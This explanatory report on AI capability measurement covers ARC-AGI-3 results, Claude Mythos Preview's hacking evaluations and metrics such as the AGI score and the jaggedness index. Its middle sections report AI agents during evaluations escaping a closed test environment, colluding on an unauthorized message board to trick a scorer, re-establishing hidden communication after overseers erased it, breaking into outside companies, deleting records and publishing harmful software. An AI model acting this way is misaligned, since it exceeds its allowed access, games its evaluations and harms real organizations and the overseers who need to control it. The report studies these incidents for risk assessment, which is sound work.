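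Later models described the games more abstractly. The foundation observed that Opus 4.8 treated what it saw as objects and systems rather than pictures, though it still pursued wrong sub-goals. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections. Astra went further and invented a shorthand for each game. For one game, its notes listed the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, where the control for each was, and the order in which to extend or shorten them. With notes like these, a model can turn separate observations into rules it can plan with, which the spring models had failed to do.

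In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of the sealed environment where the programs ran.

Before the launch, the foundation expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it succeeded. Instead, leading models tended either to fail at a game or, once they had worked out its rules, to play it about as efficiently as people do.

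### What the harness contributed

A simpler cause of some early failures was that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. OpenAI staff found this when they investigated the model's score of 7.8%. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, and once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The same problem may partly explain why GPT-5.5 tended to reopen settled questions.

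Astra's score also depended on the harness. It scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with reasoning switched off, but only 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. In the standard harness, it did worse with low reasoning effort (17.5%) than with no reasoning (35.2%). This may be because a model without private reasoning does its working in the visible reply, which the standard harness carries forward.

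The foundation had good reason to keep its harness simple, because people who build a harness for particular games can put their own insight into it. In early trials, a harness from researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI published its result, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes results from both kinds of harness.

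OpenAI cited the 99.9% score in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and many news reports compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those scores come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in two months, so better models explain much of the progress.

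The higher number is usually more relevant for judging danger, however, because anyone who wants to use a model for harm can choose the software around it. Even that number may be too low if someone later builds a better harness. The Next Web also reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, although the model's official score was 30.2%. The more Nvidia's engineers knew about the games, the less of that success can be credited to the model.

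### How much warning the score gave

In May, the official scores gave little reason to expect what happened by September. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both scored slightly below the best model at launch. The scoring rule partly explains this. A model scores 100% if it matches the number of moves people need on every level, 25% if it needs twice as many, and 4% if it needs five times as many. If it needs six times as many, it scores nothing, because the foundation stops it first. Most improvement therefore barely changes the score until a model is fairly close to human efficiency, when the score rises sharply.

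Better indicators were available by the summer. Each record in June and July was at least three times the previous one, so the trend looked steeper in ratios than in percentage points. OpenAI's experiment at the end of July was more informative. The company estimated that the foundation's average human tester would score 48% on the public games, only about 10 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3%, five weeks before Astra appeared. A forecaster would have learned more from testing models in several harnesses and counting the levels they finished than from the headline score.

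A low score also did not mean that a model could do little elsewhere. The foundation wrote in *ARC-AGI-3* in April that AI agents would transform software engineering, when every model it had tested was below 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, but by the time OpenAI set out to explain that score, the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. It had also beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed, so the low score did not show that it was bad at games.

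The foundation can reasonably argue that its earlier tests were useful signals. Scores on Chollet's original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed low for years while developers trained larger language models on more data. They rose sharply in late 2024, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. According to the technical report, no other test at the time showed the arrival of this ability as precisely. The report also says that ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles from 2025, tracked the improvements in reasoning that made AI coding tools commercially successful.

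This record supports using the tests to recognize a new kind of system, which is useful when developers announce breakthroughs every few weeks. The foundation's launch statement also says that the tests "predicted" such breakthroughs. But a score that stays low until the new system arrives can't be used to forecast when that system will arrive. A forecaster can infer from it only that current systems still lack something important, and within six months, ARC-AGI-3 scores were too high to support that inference.

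A rise in scores can also be hard to interpret. The foundation suspects that developers' training data covered the older puzzles so densely that models no longer had to adapt to anything new. It cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly named the colours behind the puzzles' number codes without being told them. To make such coverage harder in ARC-AGI-3, the designers gave the private games different rules from the public ones. Developers could still train models on similar games, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public.

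Witness, a private test made up of puzzle games, provides a partial check. Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 there, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thought the pattern was consistent with the model having been trained on that type of game. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation replied that one weak game could be an exception, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games. Both may be partly right, because training on similar games could have exaggerated a real improvement, though nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell by how much.

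The foundation had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI. When Astra came close to one, the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as The Next Web reports. The games are small, their goals are fixed, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. Astra's score is good evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, which a system would need to do to escape human control if people resisted. It is much weaker evidence that a model could cope with that resistance, because no game contains a person who changes the rules to stop the player from winning.

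## Claude Mythos Preview and the AI break-ins of summer 2026

On 7 April 2026, about two weeks after ARC-AGI-3 appeared, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it was withholding from general release because of its skill at hacking. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. None of the models involved is known to have reached 10% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness at the time.

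### What Mythos Preview could do

Breaking into a computer usually takes skill at finding a flaw in its software and at building an exploit, which is a program or piece of data that takes advantage of the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the model did both for every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it found was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in a video program that researchers test unusually heavily.

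The larger change was in building exploits. Given a set of known flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and gained partial control in 29 further cases. In Anthropic's tests on about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers without security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one the next morning. This matters for misuse because the model supplied a skill its users lacked.

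Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic kept the details secret. Security contractors did review 198 of the model's reports by hand, and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and open-source developers access to the model so they could repair important software before other AI developers had similar models.

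The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on another simulation based on industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version of the model took over the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026).

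These simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones, because no security staff were defending them and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. The simulations left out people who notice an intrusion and respond to it, and this is the part of a real attack where handling novelty should matter most.

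Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later examined whether Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, which mostly reflects skill at building exploits. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several benchmarks. Epoch found that they were only partly right, because some of those results came from an early version of Mythos Preview and several of the tests were too easy to separate the best models.

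Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organizations reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Project Glasswing had provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of internet software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, though other AI tools had already searched the code. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

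### The missing ARC-AGI-3 score

Mythos Preview does not appear to have an ARC-AGI-3 score. Because the model was not public, outsiders could not run their own benchmarks on it, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos #3*. Restricting access to a dangerous model to prevent misuse can also prevent independent testing. ARC Prize later declined to run its verified tests on another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, because the company's data-retention terms would have exposed the private test questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. In July, The Decoder reported an ARC Prize figure of around 20% for Anthropic's "Fable-class" models, but that is weak evidence of how Mythos Preview, announced in April, would score.

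The comparison therefore has to rest on other models from that spring, and GPT-5.5 is the most useful of them. It was close to the early version of Mythos Preview at hacking, and scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, although it almost never managed to build an exploit in Anthropic's tests. The two models differed greatly in a dangerous skill, but their scores on the games were too close to help anyone decide which one needed closer watching.

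Mythos Preview might have scored considerably higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games than Opus 4.6, since it was a larger model and better at most things, so we can't assume that it would also have scored below 1%. If it had done much better, its score would have shown that it was unusual, but GPT-5.5 would still be an example of a model that was good at hacking and scored near zero.

### Marcus's objection

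Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, thought the announcement was overblown. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he observed that the model was no better at biology than its predecessor and called it "tuned to particular things, not a giant advance towards general intelligence". In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, he also argued that Anthropic had switched off a layer of protection in one of its demonstrations, that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of what Mythos Preview did, and that the new model was only incrementally better than other recent ones.

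In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, the writer Cal Newport also saw steady progress, pointing to a well-known hacking benchmark on which Opus 4.6 had scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%. The same models produced two and 181 exploits for Firefox, respectively. Both comparisons can be accurate, because steady improvement looks sudden on any measure that counts only tasks above a certain difficulty. The blogger Scott Alexander gives the example of an AI that starts at an IQ of 100 and gains a point a year. In the twentieth year, it would go from doing none of the tasks that need an IQ of 120 to doing all of them. The number of working exploits is still the measure that matters to someone running a hospital's computers.

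If Marcus is right that Anthropic tuned the model to particular tasks, the hospital is in no less danger, because an exploit works equally well whether or not the system that wrote it understands biology. If the gain was confined to software, though, the model's hacking results are no reason to expect it to help someone make a pathogen. But his argument also implies that a company can produce a dangerous ability without coming much closer to general intelligence, and presumably could do the same for another ability if it had the data. If he is right, the fact that AGI is still far off is less reassuring.

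Marcus's practical points bear more directly on risk, though not all of them are reassuring. An exploit that works only with a protection switched off is less dangerous than one that works on an ordinary computer, although Carlini and colleagues also describe an exploit that got past a browser's protections. If Marcus is right about downloadable models, Mythos Preview is less special but the general situation is worse, because no company can withdraw a model that people have already copied. He thought the demonstration showed that regulation and technical defences needed attention, and denied only that the threat was immediate.

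### Whether the ability was narrow

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have its hacking abilities, which they attribute to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. This explanation is plausible, because a programmer who understands a flaw well enough to repair it already knows most of what is needed to exploit it.

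Mythos Preview's other results also suggest a broad gain. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) found that the model led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks on which Anthropic had published a comparison with competitors, with a median lead of 13.1 points. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, also put the model above the company's earlier trend. Mowshowitz reports Naam's reply that this was no acceleration for the field as a whole, because Claude had gone from substantially behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. That would still be a broad gain for Claude.

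The word "explicitly" leaves some room for Marcus's view. Developers train models heavily on programming, and Carlini and colleagues mostly looked for a type of flaw that existing tools can confirm without error. Given the explanation of uneven abilities in *ARC-AGI-3*, one would expect models to be unusually good at this kind of hacking. The model probably improved broadly, and hacking was one of the areas where that improvement had the largest effect.

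If so, hacking supports the idea that breadth makes a model more dangerous. A model trained only on hacking exercises might never have learned enough about browsers and operating systems to find flaws in them. But that breadth is competence across many kinds of skilled work that people have written about at length, and ARC-AGI-3 deliberately removes the advantage of having read about something. GPT-5.5 had plenty of that breadth but almost none of the ability that ARC-AGI-3's games measure.

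### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Until July, the evidence about hacking came mostly from tests and from people looking for flaws to fix. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The company called this "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, with their usual safeguards deliberately reduced.

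OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected. The company called the episode a "warning shot" and said that other developers' models, including ones anyone can download, would soon be as capable.

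Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, which also studies AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. An internal research model accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

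The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Most of them had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they had read that the scorer would also check how a solution was found. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. The agents kept attacking another company for days after they had what they needed, which gained them no points.

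### Claude's break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. In each case, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

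The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. It copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model broke into another company's systems but stopped once it concluded that the systems were real.

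Anthropic at first described these events as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. In a harsher assessment in September 2026, it found that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly in pursuit of its task. When researchers restarted the model partway through and made the evidence clearer, it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the Claude models had concealed their actions or had goals beyond their assigned exercise.

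More cases followed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that the UK institute reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test that deliberately gave it access. OpenAI disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners.

### What the break-ins required

The table sets the models' parts in these events beside their official ARC-AGI-3 scores in the standard harness.

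| Model | Part in the break-ins | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems in January | 0.50% (released version) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked one company in four test runs | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5% of the activity in the Hugging Face case | 7.8% |
| OpenAI's internal model | Most of the activity in the Hugging Face case | None known |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 systems installed | None known |
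| Anthropic's internal model | Broke into one company, then stopped | None known |

The attacks required different levels of skill. The Hugging Face attack used at least three previously unknown flaws, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July needed only basic, well-known techniques, so a model could cause real damage without the abilities that had made Mythos Preview famous. It did need persistence, as the Claude runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

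Some of the agents also had to deal with obstacles that nobody had prepared them for, an ability that ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its software, and it tried different ways of getting one until it succeeded. In early July, OpenAI's security team unknowingly erased the agents' message board while fixing a related problem. Within days of the fix, the agents had found another way to post messages and reach the internet. This is good evidence that serious harm requires adaptability. However, the agents were adapting within computing, which they already knew extremely well, and a model may be resourceful there and still be helpless in an unfamiliar game. It is also unclear how OpenAI's internal model would have done on the games, so the attack does not show that a system with a very low score could have carried out the hardest parts.

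The Hugging Face agents also helped one another by dividing up the work, sharing discoveries and continuing what others had begun. OpenAI thinks this took them well beyond what any single agent could have done. ARC-AGI-3 and most hacking tests evaluate one agent at a time, so their scores may not reflect abilities that agents have only as a group.

### Which tests gave warning

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not predict the break-ins. Opus 4.7 had one of the lowest scores of any leading model that spring, yet it attacked a real company in four runs. A low score could at most have supported the narrower claim that such a model would struggle against defenders who kept changing their methods, and nobody tested that claim with Opus 4.7.

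Hacking tests did much better. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Epoch argued that the attack should not have surprised anyone who followed these tests. By then Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both reliably take over the UK institute's simulated company network, and GPT-5.6 Sol had found new flaws in widely used software during another evaluation. The institute had also cut its estimate of how long AI hacking ability took to double, from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that faster rate.

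Epoch argued only about what the models could do and treated their decision to attack as a separate matter. One of the incident's investigators described her surprise in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Someone could have known from the benchmarks that these models were able to break into a company and still not have expected hundreds of them to do it over a test score.

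There had also been hints of how the models would behave. The UK institute had described a model that was accidentally given an impossible task and tried to get into the system running the test. OpenAI's agents were in a similar position. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled the July security problem did not realize what this meant. Anthropic had seen milder recklessness in earlier models, but its pre-release checks did not warn it of behaviour this serious. It had never run a hacking exercise that had some signs of being simulated and others of being real, and that could not be solved within the rules.

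Several of these break-ins also involved misunderstandings. The OpenAI agents were wrong about the scorer, and Anthropic's internal model mistook the internet for a replica for most of its run. Better judgement about an unfamiliar situation might have prevented some of the harm, so a lack of generality may have made these systems more dangerous. A lack of generality cannot be the whole explanation, since Opus 4.7 had correctly identified its target as real. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs when Anthropic later reconstructed the Mythos 5 incident. Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in roughly 30%. Anthropic attributes at least part of the improvement to changes in training, but it is cautious about the figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

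## Two scores for uneven systems: the AGI score and the jaggedness index

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 was one of the best models at hacking but scored below 1% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. No single test describes a system that uneven. Researchers had already proposed two ways to score such systems. The "AGI score", from October 2025, adds up a system's scores on ten abilities. The "jaggedness index", which staff at Google DeepMind proposed three months later, measures how much a system's abilities vary in strength.

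### Ten abilities with ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of an adult's abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which it considers the best-validated model of human cognition. Psychologists built the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and grouping the tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group suggests a broad ability, such as reasoning, with narrower abilities beneath it. The paper leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch, and scores ten broad abilities out of 10 points each.

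| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Many of the tasks resemble those that psychologists give people. To test long-term memory storage, a user might ask the model to summarize the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. To test one part of reasoning, the model plays a card-sorting game and has to infer an unstated rule from feedback on whether each move was right. There is no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model by hand with the best tests available at the time, so two graders may arrive at different totals.

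A third of GPT-5's 30-point gain in AGI score came from seeing, hearing and speaking. Hacking is not one of the ten abilities scored, so learning to break into a hospital's computers would not directly raise a model's score.

### What the ceiling removes

Even in the abilities it covers, the score ignores any further strength once a model has earned all 10 points. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, for work no harder than school calculus and contest problems, so later models could not score higher. A year later, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) listed a result of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. OpenAI had also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. According to the company, an even stronger model had produced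 the proof, and Astra then formalized and checked it.

Hendrycks and colleagues intended this ceiling because they wanted to describe human-level AI, not the combined skill of all educated people. Without it, a pocket calculator's speed could make up for its lack of every other ability. The invented grain trader would get about one point for quick arithmetic, which fairly reflects how little it resembles an educated adult but doesn't measure how much it could affect the price of bread. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of dangerous AI separately. "Pandemic AI" could engineer and produce a new pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or financial systems. They write that strategically important systems like these can arrive before or after AGI.

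Most published criticism of the score is that it rates uneven systems too highly. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on long-term memory storage still gets 9 points for its speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) looks for an alternative to the plain average used to calculate the total. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, would cut GPT-5's score from 57% to zero because it scored zero on long-term memory storage. That might better measure whether GPT-5 thinks like an educated adult, but it would be a worse measure of danger, since a zero in one area would hide strengths in all the others.

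Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total can mislead. A system with 90 points and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten results alongside the total. Developers work around this weakness by giving a model very long documents to read or letting it search for what it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give an illusion of generality and break down when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated experience.

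The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a partial counterexample, because they used a message board to continue one another's work for days. The board was enough for them to break in, even though using one would not earn a model any points for memory.

### No newer official score

Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still took its figures for a leading model from the 2025 results. After two technology executives suggested that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society checked Astra against a long list of proposed tests for general intelligence and found that nobody had directly tested it on some of them.

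Astra's total AGI score is therefore unknown, but its rise from near zero to a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, another human-relative test, could have added only about 3 points. In their 2025 table, Hendrycks and colleagues place the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 was missing only 3 points. GPT-5's other 40 missing points were mostly in memory, speed and vision.

### How the jaggedness index works

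Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, begin by putting every result on a common scale. For task *i*, let *x* be the model's result, *μ* the human average and *σ* the standard deviation, which measures how much people's results vary. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the model beats or trails the human average. Morris and colleagues then limit it to a range from −*C* to *C*, and use *C* = 3 as an example:

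$$z'_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right)$$

They need a limit like this because the fraction can become enormous or even infinite. If no person can do a task, every human result is the same, so *σ* is zero and the division fails.

The set of limited z-scores is the model's "jaggedness profile". The jaggedness index, *J*, is their standard deviation across the *N* tasks, where *z̄′* is their average:

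$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z'_i-\bar{z}')^2}$$

A jaggedness index of 0 means that the model is better than people by the same margin on every task, or worse by the same margin on every task. A model that is uniformly slightly worse than people therefore gets the same index as one that is uniformly far better.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models and two tests. One test is the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 15 questions, on which people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The other is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the contest, so its z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99. It scored 41% on the puzzles, which gives (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02.

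| Model | AIME z-score | ARC-AGI-1 z-score | Average | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the jaggedness index is half the distance between the two z-scores. The newer Gemini model was more capable than the older one, and its index was 0.60 lower because it had improved more at the puzzles, where the older model was weak, than at mathematics.

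Morris and colleagues compare the models with experts on mathematics but with ordinary adults on the puzzles. If they had used ordinary adults for both, both models would probably have reached the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would have made their jaggedness indices 2.01 and 1.26.

Each test also has a maximum z-score. A perfect 15 on the contest gives only 2.50, and a perfect result on the puzzles gives 1.57, so neither test can measure an ability extreme enough for the limit of 3 to matter. A model that made no mistakes on either test would have an index of 0.47 and look slightly jagged, but only because people's scores were distributed differently on the two tests.

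### A spike of twelve standard deviations

Suppose a developer tests two generations of a model on hacking, reasoning, memory and vision, using tests without a ceiling. The older model is 3 standard deviations above people at hacking and the newer one is 12 above, but their scores on the other three abilities are the same.

| Model | Hacking | Reasoning | Memory | Vision | Index with limit | Index without limit |
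|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Newer | 12 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1.64 | 5.50 |

The limit turns the 12 into a 3, so the published index doesn't change. Morris and colleagues suggest watching for large changes in the index from one generation to the next as a possible early sign of danger, but that check would miss this increase. If abilities follow a bell curve, about one person in 740, or roughly ten million people worldwide, is at least 3 standard deviations above average, and nobody who has ever lived would be 12 above. A government might treat the older model as one more skilled hacker, but would have to treat the newer one as a threat its defences had never faced.

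Removing the limit would reveal the spike but not which ability it was in. A model that was 12 standard deviations above people at vision and weak at hacking could also have an index of 5.50. A full profile would name each ability and keep the original test result. For tasks that no person can do, it would need a scale that does not depend on people. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that jaggedness is a human-centred idea, and that lists of human mental abilities may lead assessors to overlook skills people don't have.

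*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), by some of the same Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a fuller profile that would cover ten faculties and give the percentage of people a system outperforms on each. The comparison group would be a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. Reporting each faculty separately would keep hacking-related strengths from disappearing into an average, but a percentage can't exceed 100, so it too would hide how far a system surpasses people. The paper's example profiles are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues also say that such tests can't replace trials in the setting where people will use a system, and that its tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, need separate tests.

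Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) rated six AI systems on 18 abilities in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They compare their method to learning that an athlete can jump two metres, which is more useful than learning that the athlete cleared 85% of the bars. The ratings varied more between abilities than between model families. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, a spike in one company's model is a reason to check its competitors' models for the same spike.

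*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how averages can also overstate a model's reliability for ordinary users. Many benchmarks count each subject once, but users run into a model's weak areas in proportion to how much of the range of tasks those areas cover. For someone planning an attack, the model can be more reliable than its average suggests, because they can use it only for the task it does best.

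### Common sense and dependence on people

Morris and colleagues think jaggedness can make a system either more or less dangerous. They use the term "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend, for a system with superhuman ability in a narrow field and too little common sense to use it safely. Such a system might give a malicious user the skill they lack, or pursue a narrowly defined goal without anticipating the consequences. Claude Mythos 5 later behaved much like this when it published harmful software to complete an exercise.

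On the other hand, a highly jagged system may be unable to carry out a complex plan that spans several fields. It would need people to fill the gaps, and they could notice what it was doing. Morris and colleagues therefore think that it arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than a smooth system would. This seems right for a system that is weak at planning or at recovering from mistakes. It would not apply to a system that is weak at mental paper folding, because evading investigators doesn't require that skill. The two systems would still have the same jaggedness index if they had the same set of z-scores, even though their low scores were on different abilities.

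An AI's need for human help also gives no protection when the people helping it want the harm to happen. The Hugging Face agents may be another exception, because they made up for one another's limits without human help. A jagged model may also contribute to rapid AI progress while people do the work it can't. Morris and colleagues note that much AI research time goes into engineering, so a model that excels at programming could speed up the work even if its research ideas were poor.

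All of this would matter less if the unevenness were temporary. Morris and colleagues, like Toner, expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it was bad at.

### Whether a rising floor gives warning

A system's floor is the level it reaches across all its tested abilities. Morris and colleagues' most practical claim is that dangerous spikes become more likely as the floor rises, because specialized skills develop more easily on a broad base. They add that catastrophic acts usually require more than one skill. A biological attack, for example, would take reasoning and practical planning as well as knowledge of biology.

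A model's weakest ability can matter a great deal. Suppose an attack has four steps that each need a different ability, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at three of them but only 10% of the time at the fourth. If the steps are independent, the whole attack works about 9% of the time. Making the three strong abilities perfect would raise this only to 10%, but raising the weak one to 60% would raise it to 51%. This is a good argument for worrying about breadth. However, a person can also make up for a model's lack of breadth. An accomplice who never failed at the fourth step would raise the attack's chance of success to 86% without any improvement in the model.

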